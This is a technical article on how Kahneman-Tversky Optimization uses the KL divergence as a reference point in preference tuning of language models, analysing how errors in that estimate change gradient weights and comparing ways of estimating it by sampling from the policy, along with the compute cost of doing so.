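# Estimating the KL reference point in preference optimisation from the log-ratios of a batch

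## Training on approval labels and the need for a reference point

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, a stage called preference tuning. A rater may compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or someone may give a single answer an approval label, marking it good or bad, as users do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Most methods were built for comparisons, but approval labels are far easier to collect. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, observe that comparisons generally come from paid raters, while ordinary users can supply approval labels at a much larger scale, and that most data from user logs does not come in pairs.

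When a rater compares two answers, they judge each against the other. An approval label applies to a single answer, so a training method that uses such labels has to supply a value to judge the answer against, called the reference point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the leading method for approval labels, uses the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy. Measuring this divergence properly would require generating new answers at every training step, so in practice software estimates it from answers already in the batch. The harm an error in this estimate can do depends on the role the exact value plays in training.

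### Log-ratio and KL divergence

The policy, π_θ, is the language model being trained. The reference model, π_ref, is frozen, and is normally a copy of the policy from just before preference tuning began. Given a prompt x, each model builds an output y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole output. The log-ratio compares the two models on one output:

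r(x,y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Every log-ratio is zero at the first step, when the two models are identical. A log-ratio of 0.69 means training has doubled the output's probability. Many papers call the log-ratio the implied reward, because successful tuning raises it for outputs that people like.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average log-ratio over outputs drawn from the policy itself:

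KL(x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y)

Suppose that a prompt allows only three outputs.

| Output | Probability, reference model | Probability, policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.50 | 0.784 | +0.45 |
| Partial answer | 0.30 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

Weighting the last column by the policy's probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, while weighting it by the reference model's probabilities gives an average of −0.25. A KL divergence is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the policy's average of log(π_ref/π_θ), which is the negative of the KL divergence, cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of π_ref/π_θ, which is at most log 1 = 0. A negative figure can therefore only come from averaging over outputs from a source other than the policy, or over too few outputs.

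### Why comparisons need no estimate

Much of preference tuning starts from a single objective, the KL-regularised one. It asks for the policy that maximises

average of r*(x,y) over the policy's outputs − β · KL(x)

where r* is a reward, a number for how good people find the output, and β > 0 is the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the known solution:

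π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x,y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and the normaliser Z(x), also known as the partition function, makes the results sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio at the optimum:

r(x,y) = r*(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

The policy in the table is such an optimum. Its rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with β = 0.1, so the scaled rewards r*/β are 2, 1 and 0. Z(x) is 4.71 and log Z(x) is 1.55. The 0.45 in the first row is 2 − 1.55.

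The sum Z(x) is easy to compute with three outputs, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 outputs of exactly 100 tokens. Sampling hardly helps, because rare outputs with very high rewards dominate an average of exponentials. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a usable estimate of Z(x) takes about 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

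Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the formula, gets round this by never using one output alone. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) the logistic function. Writing each reward in terms of its log-ratio puts log Z(x) into the difference twice, with opposite signs, and it drops out. What remains is the DPO loss for one comparison:

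L_DPO = −log σ( β · [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)] )

When the full answer is compared with the refusal, the bracket is 0.45 + 1.55 = 2. This equals the difference in scaled reward, and calculating it does not require Z(x).

The same formula can also be read as using the log-ratio of the rejected output as the reference point for the preferred one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *KTO*. They define a family of losses that subtract the expected reward of some distribution of reference outputs from an output's reward, then pass the difference through a value function. DPO belongs to this family when the distribution puts all its weight on the rejected output, y_l, so the expectation doesn't need to be estimated. Rafailov and colleagues draw a similar contrast with reinforcement learning, where omitting the normalising term can make the updates very noisy. Practitioners there either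 train a second model to predict the term or use the reward of one human-written answer in its place.

Because the normaliser cancels, the DPO loss can be the same for very different policies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with a reference model that gives output A a probability of 0.4 and outputs B and C 0.3 each. The data contain one comparison, in which B is preferred to A. A policy with probabilities 0.28, 0.42 and 0.30 for A, B and C has the same DPO loss as one with 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, because in both the log-ratio of B exceeds that of A by log 2. Yet the second policy has moved nearly all its probability to C, which nobody rated. The paper suggests that the missing normaliser explains likelihood displacement, in which DPO training often lowers the probability of preferred outputs along with that of rejected ones.

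### One output and one label

Suppose the data contain only the full answer, with a thumbs-up, and its scaled reward is 2. On the prompt in the table, the optimal policy gives it a log-ratio of 0.45. On another prompt, where every output the reference model can write is just as good, log Z(x) is 2 and the optimal log-ratio is zero, since there is nothing to improve. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference in log-ratio comes entirely from Z(x). This term depends on outputs that are not in the data, and without a second output for the same prompt, it does not cancel.

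One response is to supply the normaliser. Richemond and colleagues train a network to predict β · log Z(x) from the prompt. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward by its rank among sampled outputs of the reference model, which gives Z(x) the same known value for every prompt, though their method needs numerical scores and not merely a thumb. KTO leaves Z(x) alone and subtracts a reference point instead. In its current form the loss is

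z0 = KL(x)

v(x,y) = λ_D · σ( β · [r(x,y) − z0] ) if the output is desirable

v(x,y) = λ_U · σ( β · [z0 − r(x,y)] ) if the output is undesirable

L_KTO = average over the data of λ_y − v(x,y)

where λ_y is λ_D for a desirable output and λ_U for an undesirable one. Lowering the loss means pushing the log-ratios of desirable outputs above z0 and those of undesirable outputs below it. The logistic function is steepest where r(x,y) equals z0 and flattens on either side, so z0 also decides which examples the policy learns most from. Training software treats z0 as a constant, which means that the policy receives no direct push to change it.

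The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and can compensate for an imbalance between the two. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, an early version of the KTO paper recommends keeping λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) between 1 and 4/3. If the data contain ten undesirable outputs for each desirable one, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 13.33.

The shape of the loss comes from prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based on experiments with monetary gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman described the perceived value of an outcome z as (z − z_ref)^α for gains and −λ(z_ref − z)^α for losses, with median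 values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, so losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as winning it. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and the S-shaped curve, but replaced the power function with the logistic function because the exponent makes optimisation difficult. They also split λ into λ_D and λ_U, whose recommended values slightly favour gains, the reverse of the human pattern. They dropped the theory's account of how people misperceive probabilities, arguing that people never see a model's full distribution of outputs, but Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later restored it in *Humanline*. Prospect theory is therefore a reason to use a reference point, but not a reason to set it at the KL divergence.

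The KTO paper's closest test to real approval data used Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the OpenAssistant collection of conversations, with only one output kept per prompt. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the KTO-tuned model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full comparisons. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly four points either way, so the two methods tied, but KTO used 72% less data. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the KTO loss, including z0, to train models that write code.

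### What an exact reference point cancels

If z0 is exact, and computed separately for each prompt, it removes the normaliser from single outputs much as the rejected output removes it from comparisons. The argument takes a few lines of algebra, worked out here from Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimum:

r(x,y) = r*(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Average both sides over the policy's own outputs for the prompt x. The left side becomes the KL divergence, which is z0. On the right, write m(x) for the policy's average reward; log Z(x) is the same for every output, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

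z0 = m(x)/β − log Z(x)

Subtract the second line from the first, and log Z(x) disappears:

r(x,y) − z0 = [r*(x,y) − m(x)] / β

In the example, the policy's average scaled reward is 0.784 × 2 + 0.173 × 1 = 1.74. Subtracting log Z(x) = 1.55 gives 0.19, the KL divergence found earlier. The full answer is 0.45 − 0.19 = 0.26 above the reference point, the same as the difference between its scaled reward and the average, 2 − 1.74. The partial answer is 0.74 below the reference point, since 1 − 1.74 = −0.74.

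In these lines, β is the weight on the divergence penalty in the regularised objective. KTO's loss has its own β, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduce as a degree of risk aversion. A larger β makes the value function flatten sooner. An early version of the paper gave this β the same meaning as in DPO. For a desirable output, the input to the logistic function is r*(x,y) − m(x) if the two βs are equal, and twice that if KTO's β is twice the other.

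The subtraction still leaves an average reward, so KTO with an exact z0 scores an output by how far its reward exceeds the average for the policy's current outputs on the same prompt, not by its absolute quality. In reinforcement learning, this margin is called the advantage. The raw log-ratio is also a margin, but over log Z(x), a kind of average over the reference model's outputs. The two baselines differ by the KL divergence, which is zero when training starts and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Late in training, an output's reward can therefore be well above log Z(x) but well below the policy's average.

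The identity holds even if the policy has not reached the optimum for the true reward, r*. Rafailov and colleagues' formula shows that any policy is optimal for some reward, namely β times its own log-ratio, so the identity holds at every training step with that implied reward in place of r*. It does not show that minimising the KTO loss leads to the optimum of the regularised objective, which is a stronger claim.

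It also depends on the words "for each prompt". The early version of the paper defined the reference point as the expected reward over all prompts, on the idea that people judge an output against everything they have seen. That expectation equals β times the average KL divergence plus β times the average of log Z(x), and the paper dropped the second term by assuming that the partition function averages to zero. This must refer to log Z(x), since Z(x) is always positive. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes one constant Z for all the prompts in a batch. This is a fair objection to a shared reference point, but an exact z0 for each prompt does not require that assumption.

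The KL divergence is also much easier to estimate by sampling than Z(x), because it averages log-ratios rather than exponentials. In Matrenok and colleagues' case, with standard normal rewards and β = 0.1, the scaled rewards average 100 under the optimal policy and log Z(x) is 50, so the log-ratios follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. A hundred outputs would be enough to estimate z0 to within about one nat, whereas estimating Z(x) would take about 10^40.

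Those hundred outputs have to be sampled from the policy for that one prompt, however. Exact calculation offers no shortcut. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that computing the divergence is hard even for two finite-state language models, which are far simpler than neural ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues considered sampling from the policy during training impractical, so they estimate z0 by scoring outputs already in the batch against mismatched prompts. This means that z0 is defined as an average over the current policy's outputs, but none of those outputs are sampled. The outputs in an approval dataset came from people, other models or an earlier state of the policy, and every update changes the distribution that z0 is supposed to average over.

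## How the reference point changes what the model learns from each example

Training lowers the loss by moving the policy's parameters in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Differentiating the KTO loss for one example shows which parts of that step an error in z0 can change.

### The gradient of one example

With z0 held constant, which is called a stop-gradient, and the reference model frozen, only log π_θ(y|x) still varies with the policy's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

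−λ_D · β · σ'(β · [r(x,y) − z0]) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) if the output is desirable

+λ_U · β · σ'(β · [r(x,y) − z0]) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) if the output is undesirable

where σ'(t) = σ(t) · (1 − σ(t)) is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is the same at t and −t, so the two lines differ only in sign and in λ.

The label alone determines the direction of the push, up for a desirable output and down for an undesirable one. The reference point appears only inside σ', as part of the gradient weight λ · β · σ', so an error in z0 cannot reverse the push. *α-DPO*, a variant of DPO with an adaptive offset under stop-gradient, works similarly. In the derivative given by *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the offset changes the logistic factor but not the β in front. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the corresponding factor in DPO as an effective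 learning rate for each response, and notes that a similar analysis applies to KTO.

The slope peaks at 0.25 where r equals z0, and falls to half of that at a distance of 1.76/β, or 17.6 nats when β is 0.1. Further out it shrinks almost exponentially, which is called saturation. Ethayarajh and colleagues state as a proposition that the example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as r − z0 goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

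DPO saturates on one side only. In the form given by Guo, Li and Chen (2025) in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, its weight vanishes once the preferred output is far enough ahead of the rejected one, but rises towards β when the pair is in the wrong order. KTO saturates on both sides, so it also learns little from examples that the policy gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in this, since a desirable output with a very negative log-ratio may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that some of those examples may be hard but necessary, and that ignoring them can make the policy underfit.

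Their ablations suggest that the shape of the value function matters. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Replacing the logistic function with its logarithm, which removes saturation on one side, lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 53.5% to 42.5%. Replacing it with a straight line lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 6.1%. The reference point z0 affects the gradient only because the value function is curved. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so z0 would drop out.

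### Moving z0 by 20 nats

Take β = 0.1 and three outputs, and let the reference point move from 0 to 20.

| Label | Log-ratio r | σ' with z0 = 0 | σ' with z0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | +5 | 0.235 | 0.149 |
| Desirable | +30 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Undesirable | −20 | 0.105 | 0.018 |

Outputs with log-ratios above 10, the midpoint between the old and new reference points, gain weight, and those below it lose weight. The desirable output at +5 loses about a third of its weight, while the undesirable one loses five-sixths. The ratio of the desirable output's weight to the undesirable one's rises from 2.2 to 8.4, which is equivalent to multiplying λ_D/λ_U by 3.8 for this pair.

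That is a large change by the standards of KTO tuning. The current version of the KTO paper raises its recommended upper limit for λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) only from 4/3 to 3/2. In its experiments on UltraFeedback, doubling λ_D alone lowered GSM8K accuracy from 53.5% to 43.0%. The comparison is rough because λ_D rescales all desirable outputs equally, while a shift in z0 does not.

An optimiser also can't easily compensate for an error in z0, because the error changes the examples' weights relative to one another. AdamW, which Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, divides its steps by a running measure of gradient size, so it would largely cancel an error that scaled every weight by the same factor.

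The reference point can even reverse what the policy learns about a feature that several outputs share. Suppose that the desirable output at +30 and the undesirable one at −20 both use bullet lists, that λ_D = λ_U, and that, before weighting, the two gradients affect the policy's tendency to write lists equally strongly. If z0 is 0, the undesirable output has the larger weight (0.105 against 0.045), so the policy learns to write fewer lists. Raising z0 to 20 gives the desirable output the larger weight (0.197 against 0.018), and the policy learns to write more.

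A reversal is impossible when the conflicting labels belong to the same output, because both labels then have the same r and the same σ'. If a fraction p of raters approve and the λs are equal, the net push is (2p − 1) times the common weight, so its direction follows the majority at any z0.

Training logs can report the reward and the KL on different scales. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, defines the logged rewards as β · r but the logged KL as the divergence itself. With β = 0.1, a logged reward of 0.5 means r = 5 nats. If the logged KL is 20, the output is 15 nats below the reference point, as in the first row of the table after the shift.

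### A bound on the effect of an error

For an error ε in z0, the change in σ' is at most β|ε| times the steepest slope of σ'. Writing p for σ(t), the slope of σ' is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is largest in size where p = ½(1 ± 1/√3). Its value there is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, so

change in σ' ≤ β|ε| / (6√3) ≈ 0.096 · β|ε|

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same constant for KTO on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. Log-probabilities in those models are noisy estimates, and the paper uses the constant to bound the resulting "weight noise". An error ε in z0 enters the weight in the same way. The full gradient weight includes another factor of β, so it changes by at most λβ²|ε|/(6√3).

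With β = 0.1, an error of one nat in z0 changes σ' by less than 0.01, under 4% of its peak. An error of 5 nats can change it by 0.048, or 19% of the peak. The largest changes occur for outputs about 13 nats from the reference point. At r = z0 the curve is flat, so an error of 5 nats reduces σ' by only 6%.

Outputs far from z0 already have small weights, so the relative change in weight is more informative for them than the absolute change. The logarithm of σ' never changes faster than t, so an error ε in z0 multiplies or divides any weight by at most e^(β|ε|). For an error of 20 nats at β = 0.1, this limit is a factor of 7.4. The weight of the undesirable output in the table changed by a factor of 5.9.

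Errors in ẑ0 that average to zero still change the average update. Suppose ẑ0 is equally likely to be 20 nats too high or too low. An output exactly at the true reference point should have σ' = 0.25 but gets 0.105 either way. An output 40 nats away should have 0.018 but gets 0.054 on average. Noise in the reference point therefore gives too little weight to examples near z0 and too much to distant ones.

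### Why β and output length matter

In both limits the error appears only as the product β|ε|, so the same error in nats can do more harm when β is larger. Ethayarajh and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, but go as low as 0.01 for models already fine-tuned on the same data and as high as 0.5 when the reference model is already very capable. The weight falls to half its maximum when r is 176 nats from z0 at β = 0.01, but only 3.5 nats from z0 at β = 0.5. If z0 moves from 0 to 20, the weight σ' of a desirable output at r = 5 barely changes at β = 0.01 (from 0.250 to 0.249), but at β = 0.5 it falls from 0.070 to 0.0006, so the output contributes almost nothing to training.

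A small β protects less against errors in z0 than these figures imply, because it also lets the policy drift further from the reference model. This drift makes the log-ratios larger, which can make the errors in z0 larger too.

β sets both the height and the width of the weighting curve, so changing it has a different effect from changing the learning rate. *ξ-DPO* (2026) draws this distinction for losses built on log σ, where β also changes both the weighting of examples and the scale of the gradient. The distinction may also explain why Hugging Face advises reducing the learning rate as β decreases, even though a smaller β already lowers the peak weight. AdamW largely cancels the effect of the lower peak, while the wider curve keeps updates strong for longer.

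Length matters because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows the summation in an example for DPO, and KTO likewise does not divide by length. If the policy's log-probabilities exceed the reference model's by 0.02 nats per token on average, the log-ratio is 2 nats for an output of 100 tokens and 20 nats for one of 1,000. The KL divergence is also a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. If it is 2 nats at the shorter length and 20 at the longer, an estimate that is 25% too low is off by 0.5 nats and 5 nats respectively. At β = 0.1, only the 5-nat error is large enough to matter. In practice, the size of the error depends on where the scored outputs come from and how many of them the estimate averages.

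### Does the KL divergence stop blunt increases in reward?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer the intuition that if the model increases the reward of a desirable example "in a blunt manner", "the KL penalty also rises and no progress is made", so the model must learn exactly what makes the output desirable. The regularised objective does penalise the KL divergence, so training pushes it down. In KTO the stop-gradient removes that push, and a rise in the divergence can affect the policy only by changing the weights on examples at later steps.

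A model with just two possible outcomes makes the difference visible. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the KTO value for this case. If the reference model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives the desirable one p, then

r − z0 = (1 − p) · log( p / (1 − p) )

| p | Log-ratio r | KL divergence z0 | r − z0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
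| 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Up to p = 0.78 the reward rises faster than the divergence. Beyond that the divergence rises faster, and the loss on the desirable outcome gets worse. The intuition is therefore correct, and even understated, as a statement about the value of the loss. Training would settle at 0.78 if it differentiated through z0. Because it does not, the gradient always points towards a higher p. With β = 0.1 its σ' factor stays within 0.1% of the maximum in every row, so the policy continues towards p = 1 while its loss increases. The steps get smaller only because log p has little room left to rise.

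For desirable outputs, a rising z0 can sustain the updates instead of slowing them. If r and z0 rise together, r − z0 doesn't change, so the updates stay the same size. If r rises above z0 while z0 stays flat, which is the targeted improvement the reference point is meant to encourage, the updates shrink. For undesirable outputs already below the reference point, a rising z0 widens the gap and shrinks the updates.

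Much of the pressure to learn what distinguishes good answers comes from the opposing labels rather than from the reference point. Suppose tuning raises the share of answers with bullet lists from 10% to 90% and changes nothing else. Every answer with a list gains a log-ratio of 2.20 and the KL divergence rises to 1.76, so good and bad answers with lists all sit 0.44 nats above z0. If the λs are equal and these answers include equal numbers of each label, the updates that make lists more likely cancel those that make them less likely, and the model is left to learn features that occur mainly in the good answers. The updates would cancel just as completely if z0 were fixed at any other value common to all these answers.

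If KTO's ability to discriminate between examples comes from the labels, it should lose much of that ability when all the examples are desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO on such data with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every output in the data. With β = 0.01, KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks and supervised fine-tuning averaged 29.7. They attribute the similarity to a weaker tie to the reference model. A more direct explanation is that nearly all the weights in the gradient are equal at so small a β, so KTO's update becomes that of supervised fine-tuning times a constant. At β = 0.1, KTO averaged 31.1, with better results in mathematics and worse ones on BIG-Bench Hard, so saturation does change what the policy learns, but it does not improve every result.

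Removing the stop-gradient would not produce the missing penalty. Lowering z0 reduces the loss on desirable outputs, but raising it reduces the loss on undesirable ones, so the undesirable half of the data would push the policy away from the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the gradient of a sampled log-ratio averages to zero over the policy's own outputs, because differentiating it ignores how a change in the policy alters which outputs it generates. Backpropagating through an estimate made from such samples would therefore add noise without, on average, pushing the divergence up or down. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they use the stop-gradient for stability and that z0 "exists purely to control the loss saturation", which is more accurate than their intuition about a penalty.

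The part of the argument that still holds is that the emphasis of training shifts as the KL divergence grows. Outputs with high log-ratios, which should mostly be desirable, gain weight, and those with low log-ratios, which should mostly be undesirable, lose it. A growing share of each update therefore goes to promoting good outputs rather than suppressing bad ones. Overestimating z0 makes this shift happen earlier, and underestimating z0 delays it.

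## Estimating the divergence by sampling from the policy, and what it costs

The direct way to measure z0 is to have the policy write new outputs and average their log-ratios. For a prompt x, the training software draws K outputs y_1, …, y_K from the current policy, scores each under both models and computes

ẑ0 = (1/K) · Σ_k r(x, y_k)

Each log-ratio in the sum has expected value KL(x), by the definition of KL divergence. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any K, meaning its average over many repetitions equals z0. If the draws are independent, its variance is Var[r]/K, so halving the typical error takes four times as many outputs.

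In the earlier example with three possible outputs, the KL divergence is 0.19 nats. An estimate from a single draw has that expected value and a standard deviation of 0.53. It is negative whenever the policy produces the partial answer or the refusal, which happens 22% of the time. Averaging four draws halves the standard deviation, but the average is negative 29% of the time because one refusal or two partial answers are enough to bring it below zero.

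The outputs must be sampled from the policy's unmodified probabilities. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or with top-p truncation, which discards the least likely ones. If each of the three outputs is treated as a single token, a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95 excludes the refusal and raises the expected estimate from 0.19 to 0.35.

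### How many outputs are enough

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the spread of sampled estimates on GPT-2, a small language model they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. They generated 4,000 outputs for each of 512 prompts. The average divergence was 6.76 nats. The estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 with one output per prompt, 0.07 with five and 0.05 with ten, as the 1/K rule predicts.

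Those standard deviations appear to describe an average over all 512 prompts. If so, the typical spread for one prompt is √512 times larger, or about 3.6 nats. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the slope σ' by at most 0.035, which is 14% of its peak. It also lowers the average weight of an example exactly at the reference point, but only by about 3%. One fresh output per prompt would therefore have been accurate enough for KTO in this setting. Longer outputs require more samples. If tokens contribute independently to the log-ratio, its variance grows in proportion to length, so an output ten times as long requires ten times as many samples for the same precision.

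A single value shared by the whole batch is easier to estimate. With 32 prompts and one output for each, the spread falls from 3.6 nats to 0.6.

### Getting more from each output

A popular alternative to the plain average is an estimator that the researcher John Schulman proposed, often called k3:

k3 = exp(−r) − 1 + r

The average of exp(−r) = π_ref/π_θ over the policy's outputs is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1 as long as the policy can produce every output the reference model can. The term exp(−r) − 1 therefore averages to zero, so adding it leaves the estimate unbiased. It also makes every estimate non-negative, because exp(t) is never below 1 + t. In the three-output example, k3 reduces the standard deviation of a one-draw estimate from 0.53 to 0.42.

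When the two models are close, the added term cancels most of r and leaves roughly r²/2, which varies much less. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that k3 had a lower mean squared error than the plain average in a small simulated problem. Amini and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where the models were far apart. With one output per prompt, k3 had a standard deviation of 2.54, 16 times that of the plain average. This happened because the tuned model rarely wrote negative reviews but the original model assigned them high probability, so exp(−r) was enormous when one appeared.

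The average of k3 in that experiment was also too low, at 6.28 instead of 6.76, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Rare outputs missing from the sample could produce the same shortfall. For outputs with a large log-ratio r, exp(−r) is nearly zero, so k3 is about r − 1. The remaining nat has to come from a few outputs where exp(−r) is very large, and without them the sample average can be up to one nat too low.

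Computing k3 for each token and summing the results avoids the most extreme ratios. The sum is still unbiased when the outputs are sampled from the policy, because the divergence over whole outputs equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

Amini and colleagues use the same fact to remove part of the randomness altogether. At each position in a sampled output, their estimator replaces the log-ratio of the token that the policy happened to choose with the exact average over the vocabulary:

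ẑ0 = (1/K) · Σ_k Σ_t Σ_v π_θ(v | x, y_k,<t) · log [ π_θ(v | x, y_k,<t) / π_ref(v | x, y_k,<t) ]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary and y_k,<t is the part of output k before position t. This is Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimate stays unbiased, its variance is never higher than that of the plain average, and it cannot be negative because each inner sum is a KL divergence. In the GPT-2 experiment, it lowered the standard deviation for one output per prompt from 0.16 to 0.11. This roughly halves the variance, so the plain average would need about twice as many outputs to match it.

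Both models already compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary when they score an output, so the extra arithmetic is small, but memory can be a problem. Storing 100,000 probabilities at four bytes each for every position in a 1,000-token output takes 400 megabytes per model. Processing the output in slices reduces the memory needed at any one time.

These estimators still need fresh outputs from the policy. If the three-output example draws from the reference model instead, the plain log-ratio averages −0.25 and k3 averages 0.53, while the true divergence is 0.19. The added term in k3 no longer averages to zero, so it introduces a further error. The plain average is at least recognisably wrong, because a divergence cannot be negative, whereas k3 gives a plausible positive number that is almost three times the true value. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator has a similar weakness, since it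 averages exactly over the next token but still needs the preceding tokens to come from the policy.

### Why the known gradient errors matter little here

Tang and Munos warn that many open-source projects handle the KL divergence incorrectly, but the errors they describe come from differentiating an estimate. Differentiating the plain average only adds noise, and differentiating k3 gives the gradient of a different divergence, with the two models swapped. These errors matter when the divergence is a penalty in the loss, as it is in much of reinforcement learning. They don't affect KTO, because its stop-gradient means that it uses only the value of z0, and each estimator's value is correct on average.

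The advice for penalties can even be wrong for z0. Tang and Munos show that a third estimator, r²/2, gives the correct gradient when differentiated, although its value is biased. The bias is modest when the models are close: in the three-output example, r²/2 averages 0.16 instead of 0.19. In the GPT-2 experiment, where the divergence is 6.76 nats, it would average at least 22.8, because the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean. That would make the reference point more than 16 nats too high.

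### Why generation is slow

A language model must choose each token before it can calculate the probabilities for the next one, so writing an output of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential passes through the model. Scoring an existing output takes a single pass, because its tokens are already known and the hardware can process them in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this sequential dependence as the main bottleneck in training methods that generate their own data.

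The amount of arithmetic per token is similar in both cases, but generation is slower, mainly because each pass rereads the model's weights from memory, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the earlier tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) names memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed. An eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter occupies 16 gigabytes. Hardware that reads 3.2 terabytes per second needs 5 milliseconds to read the weights for each pass, or 5 seconds for 1,000 tokens, however fast it can calculate. Generating many outputs together lets them share each read of the weights, but each output needs its own KV cache.

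In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed each part of a training step for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using 32 GPUs. A step took 185 seconds on average, including 134 for generation, 18 for scoring and 31 for the update. Without generation, the step would have taken 52 seconds, so generation made it 3.6 times as long.

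In general, if generation takes a fraction s of the step, it multiplies the step time by 1/(1 − s). This fraction depends heavily on output length. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on typical production requests and 58% on a version with long reasoning chains, and cite earlier measurements from about 70% to over 90%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 37% for an eight-billion-parameter model in a low-compute first stage of training, and 81% in a second stage with long reasoning. Generation therefore makes a step about 2 times as long at 49% and more than 5 times as long at 81%.

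Most of these figures come from training on reasoning tasks, so they probably overstate the time that sampling would take for ordinary chat answers. A closer case is the task in *RollPacker* (2025) in which another language model judges the outputs, and generation still took 71% of the time there. Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter chat model on four GPUs and found that training on fresh outputs took over 12 times as long as training on a fixed dataset. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several outputs to the same prompt. Their procedure generated eight outputs per prompt and kept at most two, so estimating z0 from one output per prompt should take much less time.

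A few long outputs cause much of the delay. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a step in which 99% of the outputs finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. Cutting outputs off after a fixed number of tokens would avoid the wait, but it would bias the estimate downwards because it would leave out the later tokens' contribution to the divergence, which is never negative.

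### The additional machinery

Training software is usually slow at generating text, so developers run a separate inference engine built for fast generation. The engine needs memory for its own KV cache and often for a second copy of the policy. It also needs the new weights after every update, or its outputs will come from an older policy. In Iso and colleagues' measurements, transferring weights and preparing the engine took only 2 seconds per step. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, waking the engine and transferring weights took 15% of the time for the smaller model and 5% for the larger one.

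Gholipour and colleagues point out that the engine and the trainer can also assign different log-probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights, because their numerical methods differ. A consistent gap of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. If the policy's score came from the engine and the reference model's from the trainer, z0 would include the gap. Scoring the outputs under both models in the trainer avoids most of this error but requires another pass.

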